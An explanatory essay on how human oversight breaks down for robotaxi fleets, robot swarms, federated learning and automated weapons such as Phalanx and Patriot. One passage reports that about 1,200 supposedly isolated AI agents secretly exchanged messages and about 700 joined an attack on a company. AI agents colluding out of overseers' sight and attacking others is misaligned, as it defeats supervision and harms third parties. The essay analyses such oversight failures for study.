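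Waymo cars stopped at dark signals with their hazard lights flashing. Some stopped in the middle of an intersection, and other drivers had to swerve around them. A Mission District resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie says he heard that Waymo cars were blocking emergency vehicles, so he called the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road immediately. Waymo suspended service on Saturday evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

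Experts who spoke to Axios suspected that the blackout had also cut the mobile phone links between the cars and the remote agents. This would have been a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a system and its safeguard. In its account, Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention lost links. It also doesn't say how many cars stalled, how long they waited or how many requests they sent, so outsiders can't check how much of the disruption the backlog explains.

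Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of stopped robotaxis blocking the roads. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study and has advised NHTSA on safety, told Axios that this was "not an edge case", since California loses power all the time.

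Koopman's interpretation fits Waymo's account. Waymo's cars are designed to stop and request confirmation, which becomes a problem when nobody is free to answer. But software and operations are hard to separate, because the software determines how often cars make these requests. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment. It says they worked in smaller outages, but by December it had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco, according to Axios.

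After the outage, Waymo updated its fleet's software to give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark signals "more decisively". Waymo also promised to improve its emergency procedures, but its main technical remedy was to make the cars less dependent on human confirmation. This should prevent a similar backlog, but it also reduces whatever protection the confirmations gave. Nobody outside Waymo can judge how much protection that was without knowing how often agents stopped a car from making a mistake at a dark signal.

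### A queue of a thousand cars

A simple model can explain how a fleet with plenty of remote agents gets stuck. Suppose there are 1,000 cars, Axios's figure for Waymo's San Francisco fleet, and 70 agents, the number Waymo reported two months after the outage. Suppose also that each answer takes an agent 30 seconds, and that a car stops when it sends a request and waits for the answer. These are assumptions, not measurements of what happened in December.

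If each car drives for an hour between requests on an ordinary day, the fan-out is 3,600 ÷ 30 + 1 = 121 cars per agent, so 1,000 cars keep about 8 agents busy. The other 62 agents are free, and a car almost never waits.

In a blackout, each car might drive for only two minutes before it reaches another dark signal and asks for help again. The fan-out then drops to 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5, so the fleet needs 200 agents but has 70. Those 70 can answer 140 requests a minute, so they take 7.1 minutes to answer all 1,000 cars once. In each 7.1-minute cycle, a car drives for 2 minutes and is stopped for about 5.1. At any moment about 720 cars are stopped, with 70 getting help and 650 waiting for it.

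The queue has a limit because a car that is already waiting can't send another request. Mathematicians call this a finite-source queue and have long used it to model factories in which a few mechanics repair many machines. But the queue stops growing only when most of the fleet has stopped moving. If all the cars reach the affected area at once, more than 600 are stopped within five minutes, which leaves a manager little time to notice the problem and call in more staff.

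The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. Response time includes the 30 seconds (10 in one row) that the agent spends on the answer.

| Situation | Average response | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, one hour between requests | 30 seconds | 8 |
| Blackout, two minutes between requests | 5.1 minutes | 720 |
| Blackout with 140 agents | 94 seconds | 440 |
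| Blackout with half the cars withdrawn | 94 seconds | 220 of 500 |
| Blackout with answers in 10 seconds | 23 seconds | 160 |
| Blackout with eight minutes between requests | 30 seconds | 60 |

Doubling the staff still leaves 440 cars stopped. If each car drives for eight minutes between requests, the queue nearly disappears without extra staff, and Waymo made this kind of change.

The real backlog was probably smaller than 720 cars, because the power cut affected only about a third of the city, some cars were off the road, and many crossed dark signals without contacting an agent. But Waymo's agents were also serving other cities, so fewer than 70 may have been available for San Francisco.

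### Why ordinary days are a poor guide to staffing

A fixed ratio of agents to cars works well when cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked lorry in one street and a burst water pipe across town, because their requests arrive at different times. On an ordinary day in the model, the number of cars needing help at any moment averages 8 and would usually be between 3 and 14. Twenty agents would almost always be enough, so 70 would look excessive. As the fleet grows, the fluctuations also shrink relative to the average, which could persuade a company that each agent can safely look after more cars.

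A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. Human drivers would react in different ways, but the cars run similar software, so when one requests help, the others are likely to as well. On ordinary days a bigger fleet evens out demand, but when requests are correlated like this, it lengthens the queue. A company therefore can't use records of ordinary days, however many it has, to work out how many agents it needs for such a day.

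Keeping 200 agents on duty when 8 are usually busy would be expensive, but a company can instead plan to run fewer cars when its agents are overloaded. Zoox says in its letter to the senator that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. Koopman's advice to suspend the service early follows the same principle. Reducing the number of cars works best before the queue forms, because a car that has already stopped in an intersection may need an answer before it can leave.

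San Francisco had another traffic jam involving robotaxis on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people gathered on the waterfront for fireworks. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that several autonomous vehicles stalled in traffic lanes and some reportedly ran out of battery power. Tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic and took three to four hours to remove some of the vehicles. Mayor Lurie cited both events when he asked California for stricter rules.

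Waymo reported that remote agents fell behind during the December jam, but made no such report about the July jam. A car can't move through a crowd or down a closed street even if an agent answers at once, and human drivers were stuck on the waterfront too, so stationary cars don't prove that oversight failed. The July jam exposed a different shortage, of the crews and trucks that recover a car when advice can't move it. Like remote agents, they must serve many vehicles at once, and congestion both increases demand for them and slows them down.

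### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so the law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three other cars then passed the bus.

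A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the Waymo car waited for an answer, another car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them driven by people, but nobody crashed. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its software after similar incidents.

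Nothing in the NTSB's preliminary account suggests that anyone was overloaded, and the agent answered while the bus was still loading. Waiting longer would have delayed an empty, stationary car only slightly. The process worked as Waymo had designed it until the agent gave the wrong answer, and a safely stopped car then did something dangerous. The NTSB has not determined why the agent was wrong.

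Waymo and the other companies say their cars can reject bad advice, but Markey's office cites the Austin case as a reason for doubt. Whether a car can do so probably depends on the kind of advice. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist enters it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. In Austin, the car requested help because its software could not determine with confidence whether the bus's signals were active, so it had no reliable way to recognise a wrong answer.

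Faster answers shorten the queue, as the table shows, but they give an agent less time to look. Waymo measures its agents by both correctness and handling time, and it withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake. Those measures may balance each other, but even careful agents will sometimes be wrong. In the model's ordinary day, the cars send about 1,000 requests an hour, so if agents answered one in a thousand incorrectly, they would give about one wrong answer an hour.

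Most wrong answers would be harmless, such as a mistake about whether a car needs cleaning. For the few that could endanger someone, a company could require a second agent to agree before a stopped car moves. Plenty of agents would be free to do this on an ordinary day, but during a blackout every request that needed two people would lengthen the queue. The company would therefore have to decide beforehand which questions need a second agent and which cars should stay parked.

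## Why swarms and federated systems leave no single decision to approve

The agent who misjudged the school bus in Austin had a question to answer, and a second agent could have checked the answer. In a swarm, each machine's actions depend on its interactions with the others, and there may never be a question for a person to answer. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) gives a checklist for swarms that excludes groups that have a leader or whose members are each told in advance what to do. A drone light show is therefore not a swarm if each drone flies a path that a choreographer planned in advance. Such a show is easy to oversee because a person can approve the whole plan before take-off, but a swarm has no such plan.

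### Three robots agree on a heading

Robots in a swarm often reach agreement through a "consensus update", in which each robot moves its own value towards its neighbours' values. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, simulated robots that did this every two seconds to settle on a direction of travel:

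new heading = (own heading + sum of neighbours' headings) ÷ (number of neighbours + 1)

Suppose an operator tells three robots, A, B and C, to travel on a heading of 40 degrees. Their compasses are poor, so they set off at 0, 30 and 90 degrees. They are in a row with B in the middle, and A and C can sense B but not each other.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0° | 30° | 90° |
| 1 | 15° | 40° | 60° |
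| 2 | 27.5° | 38.3° | 50° |
| 3 | 32.9° | 38.6° | 44.2° |
| 4 | 35.8° | 38.6° | 41.4° |

In the first round, B averages all three headings and turns to 40 degrees, while A averages only its own and B's and turns to 15. After four rounds, or eight seconds, the robots are within 6 degrees of one another. They eventually settle on 38.6 degrees rather than 40 because B has two neighbours and the others have one, so B's starting error counts for more.

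Neither the operator, who chose 40 degrees, nor any robot chose 38.6. A person could in principle have approved or refused A's turn from 0 to 15 degrees. Although 15 degrees is a poor heading, it is a good step towards agreement. To see that, the person would need to know the other headings, which robots can sense each other and what the next few rounds will do, and the robots would have moved on before the person could work this out. A swarm of 40 robots that updates every two seconds makes 1,200 such turns a minute. More reviewers could get through them all, but each would be judging only a fragment of the process that produces the swarm's heading.

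### What a veto does to the others

Suppose the person distrusts A and locks its heading at 0 degrees, but lets it keep moving with the group. B and C go on averaging their headings with A's, and within 15 rounds, or half a minute, both are less than 5 degrees from it, so a veto meant for A has steered the whole group. If the person instead removes A at the start, B and C settle on 60 degrees.

| What happens | Final heading |
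|---|---|
| Every robot senses its neighbours correctly | 38.6° |
| B misses C's heading once, in the first round | 27.9° |
| A person locks A at 0° | 0° |
| A person removes A at the start | 60° (B and C) |

One missed reading changes the robots' final heading by almost 11 degrees, even though every robot follows its rule perfectly afterward. An investigator who examined each robot separately would find nothing wrong.

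According to *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025), self-organised swarms tolerate the complete failure of a robot much better than a partial one, and a single robot that sends false information can severely disrupt the group. The table fits this finding, since a missing A leaves the others 20 degrees off the operator's command and a stuck A leaves them 40 degrees off. Intermittent faults are even harder to catch because the errors spread from robot to robot without a clear sign of failure, so a person who relies on an alarm may never hear one.

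Researchers call a swarm's joint behaviour "emergent". *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) gives the example of a swarm that holds a formation in open space, squeezes into a line to pass through a narrow corridor, and spreads out again. Each robot's log might show only small changes in spacing and direction. If the line blocked a corridor that people needed, no single robot's move would have been the mistake.

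An overseer must also know that a group exists. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged messages in July, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on another company. An overseer who assumed the agents worked alone and supervised them one by one would not have been looking for coordination between them.

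### When to leave a swarm alone

In the example with three robots, an operator who sees them scatter might repeat the command after two seconds. The robots would misread it again, with new errors, and start over. Walker and colleagues use the term "neglect benevolence" for the idea that a swarm can do better if its operator leaves it alone for a while after a command. Fan-out assumes the opposite, that a machine's performance declines the longer a person neglects it.

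In a test of the idea, 21 people each guided 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre field to find 40 hidden targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so keeping the swarm together helped. Each person did the task with no delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display of the robots' predicted positions.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
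|---|---|---|---|
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectedness of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

People who had to wait for the result of a command gave fewer commands, and their swarms held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as considerable support for neglect benevolence. But they also found fewer targets, so the experiment doesn't show that holding back improved the search. Frequent commands gave operators more control over the swarm's direction but broke up the group. Operators did well with different strategies.

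The better evidence that early intervention can do harm is a mathematical proof. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved that the effect exists for one class of systems and gave a method for calculating the best moment to step in. They thought people had limited ability to estimate that moment and suggested that software could help. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people can learn to come close to the best timing, and do better when a display shows them the values the robots are trying to agree on.

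People can get a sense of how a swarm behaves, at least in a laboratory task, but waiting for it to settle takes time the operator may not have. If the robots need eight seconds to settle and a hazard is five seconds away, the operator must either send a command that may scatter the swarm or send none.

Even keeping track of a swarm gets harder when its size changes sharply. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Adding two or four drones between clips made no consistent difference to accuracy. When the number jumped by eight or more, people were less accurate than at the same swarm size without a jump, and some described feeling panicked. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that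 software could often flag a missing drone, and they didn't test whether people could work out why a drone had gone or what to do about it.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The most ambitious field trials of one person directing a large group came from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In November 2021, at a mock town on an army base in Kentucky and Tennessee, a commander wearing a virtual reality headset sent small drones and ground robots to search buildings and deal with simulated enemies. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

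They estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, speech and noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or about 3 per cent, were above the threshold for overload. The longest continuous period above it lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, during a shift with persistent network failures.

The commanders managed this because they rarely dealt with individual robots. They started a mission plan the team had prepared, then added "tactics" such as searching a particular building. A central software dispatcher chose suitable vehicles nearby, and the vehicles planned their own routes. Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments, according to an Oregon State University account.

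One commander felt "red lined" when this arrangement broke down and he had to pick vehicles by hand. On one occasion, the dispatcher couldn't reliably separate real drones from simulated ones, and a wrong choice could have endangered the crew on the launch area. He was approving machines individually for safety, and doing so overloaded him.

Robots often blocked one another after a mass launch. Commanders normally waited for them to sort themselves out, consistent with neglect benevolence. On the day important visitors came to watch, the commander stepped in sooner to get the swarm moving, and the workload estimates rose above the threshold. When the commander's display fell at least half a minute behind, he was "flying blind," as he put it, and kept issuing orders without an accurate picture of where the vehicles were.

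The answer is yes, with some qualifications. Both commanders had helped to develop the system. The count of robots included simulated ones, and the largest deployment, with 140 real vehicles in the launch area, had two commanders. Other people changed batteries and watched for danger on the ground. Adams and colleagues measured how hard the commanders worked, not how many of the swarm's mistakes they would have caught. A dispatcher assigned the vehicles, so OFFSET wasn't leaderless in the checklist's sense, and a person could approve a tactic at that central point before any robot moved.

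### Platoons and robotaxis that block one another

A platoon is a line of vehicles, usually lorries, that follow each other closely and coordinate their speed by radio. Suppose the lorries travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) with gaps of 12.5 metres. If one brakes and the next brakes equally hard after a delay, the gap between them shrinks by the speed multiplied by the delay. If a radio message triggers the braking in 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks by 2.5 metres. A person who reacts in 0.69 seconds, the fastest average among the takeover studies, would need about 17 metres and would hit the lorry in front. Nobody can react fast enough to approve braking in such a platoon, and a remote overseer who stops the third lorry also stops every lorry behind it.

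A platoon of lorries can behave dangerously even when each lorry's response looks reasonable. Suppose every lorry brakes 20 per cent harder than the one ahead, as a precaution. If the leader slows gently, at 2 metres per second squared, the fourth lorry has to brake at about 3.5 and the sixth at 5, which is close to an emergency stop for a loaded lorry. Engineers call a platoon "string stable" if disturbances don't grow as they travel down the line. They have to establish this for the whole platoon, because a test of one lorry following another would show only slightly cautious braking.

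People can still approve the speed, the minimum gap and which vehicles may join. They must also decide in advance what happens when messages stop, for instance that a lorry drops back and relies on its own sensors. Cars that agree by radio on who crosses a junction first need a similar rule. If one car's message arrives late, two cars may have different versions of the crossing order, and each may enter the junction correctly according to its own version.

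Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut had the reverse problem: they formed a group, but nobody managed them as a group. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed from images of the jam that some robotaxis were blocking others. He suggests that clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car and every request for help as independent.

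Suppose three cars are stuck at a junction, with the first waiting for the second to move, the second for the third, and the third for the first. If each car's request goes to a different agent, all three agents can correctly answer "wait", and the jam remains. Someone looking at the whole junction could tell one car to back up. Smith offers his explanation as speculation, and a shortage of agents may have mattered more. But hiring more agents would not clear this jam, while putting one agent in charge of the whole junction might. Waymo could do this because it runs all the cars, but it would be harder with three companies whose cars don't share a control room.

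### A round of federated learning

In federated learning, several devices or organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Suppose the robotaxi fleets of three cities train a model this way to set how far from a stopped bus a car should begin to slow down. A real model may contain millions of numbers, but this one contains only that distance, which starts at 20 metres.

1. A central server sends the value 20 to all three fleets.
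2. Each fleet adjusts it to fit its own recordings. The first arrives at 22 metres from 1,000 recordings, the second at 23 metres from 1,000, and the third at 12 metres from 2,000.
3. The fleets send back their new values and the number of recordings, but keep the recordings themselves.
4. The server averages the values, giving more weight to fleets with more recordings: (1,000 × 22 + 1,000 × 23 + 2,000 × 12) ÷ 4,000 = 17.25 metres.
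5. All three fleets receive 17.25 and the next round begins.

The third fleet's update makes cars in every city start slowing 2.75 metres later. The fleet may have sent 12 metres because its traffic is so slow that 12 metres is enough, or because someone labelled its near misses as safe passes. The update is the same in both cases, so an overseer could tell them apart only by checking the recordings. Some systems also encrypt the updates so that the server can read only their total, which protects the fleets' privacy but also hides the third fleet's figure.

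The server could limit the damage by taking the middle value, 22, instead of the average. One bad fleet would then have little influence, but so would a fleet that reports accurately from unusual conditions, such as the only one that drives in snow.

Federated learning does leave people something to approve, since they can test the combined model before any car uses it. They don't have to finish in seconds, so the main obstacle is a lack of information. A test can reveal faults only in the situations it covers. If the third fleet's error affects buses stopped at night and the test contains only daytime scenes, the model will pass.

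### Steering by goals, boundaries and formations

Some researchers reply that nobody needs to approve a swarm's individual moves, because a person can direct the group through its goal, the area it may enter or the shape it takes. A shepherd moves a flock without instructing each sheep, and *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026) tested that comparison in virtual reality. Its 24 participants had 90 seconds to drive a simulated flock of 25 into a pen with a robot sheepdog. They either steered the dog with a joystick or gave it commands such as "flank left" and "drive", which it carried out by following the flock's outer boundary. On average, they penned 20 animals with the commands and 10 with the joystick, and they found the commands less tiring.

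This is good evidence that people steer a group better when they work with its overall shape, and OFFSET also supports this. But success was measured by how many animals reached the pen, and an overseer may care most about the one that didn't. Loose flocks sometimes split, and a single stray could distort the software's estimate of where the flock was, so Yadav and colleagues made the software ignore breakaway groups of fewer than three. That is sensible for herding, but if the strays were armed drones or cars, the software would be ignoring the ones that most needed attention. Many participants wanted to be able to take direct control when the commands weren't enough, for example when the flock split.

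A boundary also does little to control what happens inside it. A fleet that stays within its permitted streets can still jam a junction. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on teams of people and swarms in emergencies, argues that control is meaningful only if operators can see what matters, tell how uncertain the machines are, and contest and override the machines' actions. A map that shows a swarm as one coloured patch makes the swarm easier to steer, but may hide the information an operator would need to object.

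Designers can instead restore central control. In *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) consider it "virtually impossible" to keep a person in the loop of a decentralised swarm, though high-level oversight remains possible. For missions where failure could kill people, they recommend a central controller that a person can supervise as it works. They claim that this design, with backups, outperforms the alternatives on every measure. But in their own comparison, which uses qualitative ratings, decentralised swarms score higher on fault tolerance and on coping with poor communications.

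OFFSET had that weakness. Whenever the mobile network needed a restart, the team also had to restart the dispatcher and every vehicle. On one windy afternoon, this kept most of the real robots on the ground for the first hour and a half.

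## Weapons and cyber attacks that leave seconds to respond

Officers in a single control room direct a warship's weapons, so they have a definite decision to make, unlike the operator of a leaderless swarm. But they may not have time to make it, because a missile flying a few metres above the waves stays below the horizon, where the ship's radar can't detect it, until it is close.

### A missile comes over the horizon

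Radar waves bend slightly around the Earth, so a ship can detect a low missile a little beyond the visible horizon. Engineers estimate the distance in kilometres with this formula, in which both heights are in metres:

radar horizon ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

A radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying 5 metres above the water until it crosses the horizon, 27.6 kilometres away. A missile flying just below the speed of sound, at 300 metres per second, covers that distance in 92 seconds. A supersonic missile flying at 800 metres per second takes 35 seconds.

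The crew can't use all of this time. Suppose the ship's interceptor missiles average 500 metres per second and must hit the attacker at least 2 kilometres away. The first interceptor may miss, so the crew wants to fire it early enough to leave three seconds to check the result and time to fire another.

| Time after the missile crosses the horizon | Subsonic missile | Supersonic missile |
|---|---|---|
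| Last moment to fire the first of two interceptors | 70 s | 10 s |
| Last moment to fire a single interceptor | 81 s | 28 s |
| Impact | 92 s | 35 s |

If the radar needs 5 seconds to separate the supersonic missile from reflections off the waves, the crew has 5 seconds left to understand the warning, decide and fire. An alert crew might manage this once, but probably not for four missiles arriving from different directions. The subsonic missile leaves the crew more than a minute, which is enough for a person to approve each shot if the crew expects an attack.

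A higher radar gives the ship more time than a faster crew would. An aircraft circling above the ship at 3,000 metres could detect the same missiles about 235 kilometres away, giving nearly 5 minutes' warning of the supersonic one and 13 minutes of the other. The ship needs automatic defences mainly when it has no such aircraft or when a missile gets past its other defences.

### What Phalanx and Aegis do by themselves

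Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radars, entered service in 1980 and is often a US Navy ship's last defence. In automatic mode it searches for targets, checks whether an object's speed and course make it a threat to the ship, aims, fires and corrects its aim by tracking its bullets. Once it has destroyed the target, it moves on to the next. In manual mode it does the same up to the point of firing, then waits for an operator.

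The Phalanx gun has a range of about 1.5 kilometres. If wreckage from a missile destroyed within 500 metres could still hit the ship, the gun has 3.3 seconds to stop the subsonic missile and 1.3 seconds to stop the supersonic one. An operator who reacted in 0.69 seconds, the fastest average in the takeover studies, would use more than half of the 1.3 seconds before the gun fired.

The crew still decides when to switch Phalanx to automatic, and it can order the gun to hold fire. Leaving it on standby and switching it to automatic have both gone wrong. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had known about the aircraft well before it attacked but left Phalanx on standby. In February 1991 the Phalanx on USS Jarrett, in an automatic mode, fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse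 enemy missiles, and four rounds hit the Missouri. Phalanx doesn't check whether an aircraft is friendly, so the crew has to consider what else is nearby before turning it on.

Aegis works over much longer distances and links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Paul Scharre, a former US defence official, describes its settings in *Army of None* (2018). Crews write rules, called "doctrine statements", that classify a target by features such as its speed, height, course and response to an identification signal. They also choose how much the system does when a target fits a rule. The settings range from human control of each step of the engagement to a mode called Auto-Special. In Auto-Special, the ship fires by itself unless someone stops it, and the crew can block every launch with one switch.

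A captain might therefore use Auto-Special in a war on the open ocean but avoid it in a strait with many airliners overhead. Captains exercise much of their judgement beforehand, while they still have time to assess the situation.

### The Patriot deaths of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen in two incidents, although trained crews were formally in charge.

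On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a US battery shot it down, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The UK Ministry of Defence published its findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004):

1. Patriot's software classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.
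2. The battery sent an identification signal and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed.
3. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't easily check its picture of the sky against anyone else's.
4. The crew believed that a missile was coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

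The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it. The crew could have refused to fire, but all the information they had supported firing and came from the system they were supposed to be checking.

Ten days later, a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre, a commander ordered the battery to bring its launchers to "ready", which was meant as preparation. The battery was in automatic-fire mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, without anyone there deciding to shoot at that moment.

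In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed poor identification equipment, weak links between batteries and the rest of the air defence network, and a largely automatic way of operating that taught crews to trust the software. It recommended more operator involvement. It also pointed out that real targets were rare. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even if software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about four false alarms. With nine alarms for real missiles, nearly a third of all alarms would be false.

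More human involvement would not have guaranteed a better result. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported it descending towards them. The captain himself made the decision to fire, within minutes and during a gun battle with small boats. Because the Patriot crews trusted a wrong classification and the Vincennes crew misread correct data, all three shootings could have happened even under a rule that a person must approve each shot.

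### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive doesn't ban these weapons, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

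The word "judgment" allows for a decision made in advance. A captain who turns on Phalanx because missiles are likely and no friendly aircraft are near has exercised judgement, even if nobody approves the shot. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. This flexibility makes the policy workable for ship defence, but it also makes violations hard to define.

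The directive exempts supervised defensive weapons from the senior review if they protect a crewed base, ship or vehicle against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to counter unaided, an operator can step in, and the targets are objects such as missiles rather than people. The exemption suits defences against sea-skimming missiles, which leave a crew only seconds to respond. The weapon stays near what it protects, and few harmless objects approach a warship at 800 metres per second, which reduces the risk of hitting the wrong target.

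Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon's definitions need an update as it puts AI into more weapons, because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In 2026 it also came to light that the Pentagon had revised a different document, the military's doctrine on choosing targets. It approved the revision in April without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The doctrine says that a person initiates actions in current systems, and envisages a move to systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". That would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also says that future wars "may require" completely autonomous systems, and that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for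 clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply those guidelines.

A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Phalanx has been able to select and strike targets by itself since 1980. The official's statement can be true only if Phalanx doesn't count as AI, and that depends on the definitions Tan wants to update.

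### Meaningful human control, and a swarm without a radio link

Many campaigners and governments want a stricter standard, "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu write that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and that it was central to the UN talks by 2014. They add that the term still has no agreed definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and vague.

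The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make it precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they can call their own. From this they derived two conditions for a machine:

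- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** Its actions can be traced back to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible.

Neither condition requires a person to approve individual actions, so a weapon could in principle meet both while firing too fast for anyone to intervene. A person who approves every shot without understanding the system would not meet the second condition.

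Suppose a commander sends 20 armed drones to destroy tanks in a valley. After ten minutes an enemy jammer cuts the radio link, and the drones carry on. Then an ambulance parks among the tanks, a tank crew climbs out to surrender, and the two governments agree to a ceasefire.

The commander would hold fire for the ambulance, the surrender or the ceasefire. The drones can respond to the ambulance only if their designers trained them to recognise and avoid one. Surrender is harder because it depends on what people mean by their movements. The ceasefire leaves no visible sign in the valley, so the drones can't respond to it without a communications link.

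Losing the link has less effect on tracing, because that condition depends on what somebody understood before the launch. The commander knows the valley but may not know how the drones' local rules divide up targets, and the programmer who wrote those rules knows nothing about the valley. If no single person understands both well enough to foresee the likely results, the swarm fails the tracing condition, even if the link works perfectly and someone signed the order. Training the commander with realistic exercises could fix this.

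For tracking, the commander could make permission to attack expire after three minutes without contact. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 3.6 kilometres in that time, compared with 36 kilometres in half an hour, so much less can change before it turns back. But an enemy can then stop the whole attack by jamming the drones' communications, and jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous drones. A compromise is to let each drone finish attacking a target that a person has already chosen but not look for another. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 set this rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles.

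### The side that waits

The argument against such restraint is that an enemy may not share it. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, makes this argument using the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. AI can shorten the first two steps to almost nothing, but a person still takes as long as before to decide. If the enemy removes the person, its cycle runs at machine speed, and the other side's human check becomes, in the essay's words, "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage".

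Suppose gathering and analysing information takes 60 seconds and human approval takes 30. Removing the approval step cuts the cycle from 90 seconds to 60, making it 1.5 times as fast. If AI reduces gathering and analysis to 1 second, removing approval cuts the cycle from 31 seconds to 1, making it 31 times as fast. The pressure to drop human approval therefore grows as the rest of the system gets faster, because a side that keeps it becomes slower relative to an opponent that doesn't.

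But the ratio exaggerates the disadvantage in many cases. Thirty seconds matters if the enemy can do something decisive in that time, as with the supersonic missile, but it matters little when the target is a bridge or the aircraft that will carry out the strike is 20 minutes away. The essay limits its argument to a specific class of decisions and says it isn't calling for a rush to full autonomy in lethal decisions.

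Speed can also start or widen a war that neither side wants. If two automated forces respond to each other's moves within a second, a false alarm can turn into an exchange of fire before either government knows about it. In a war game that Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation ran for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The game shows how this could happen without any machine malfunctioning, though one game with human players can't show how likely it is.

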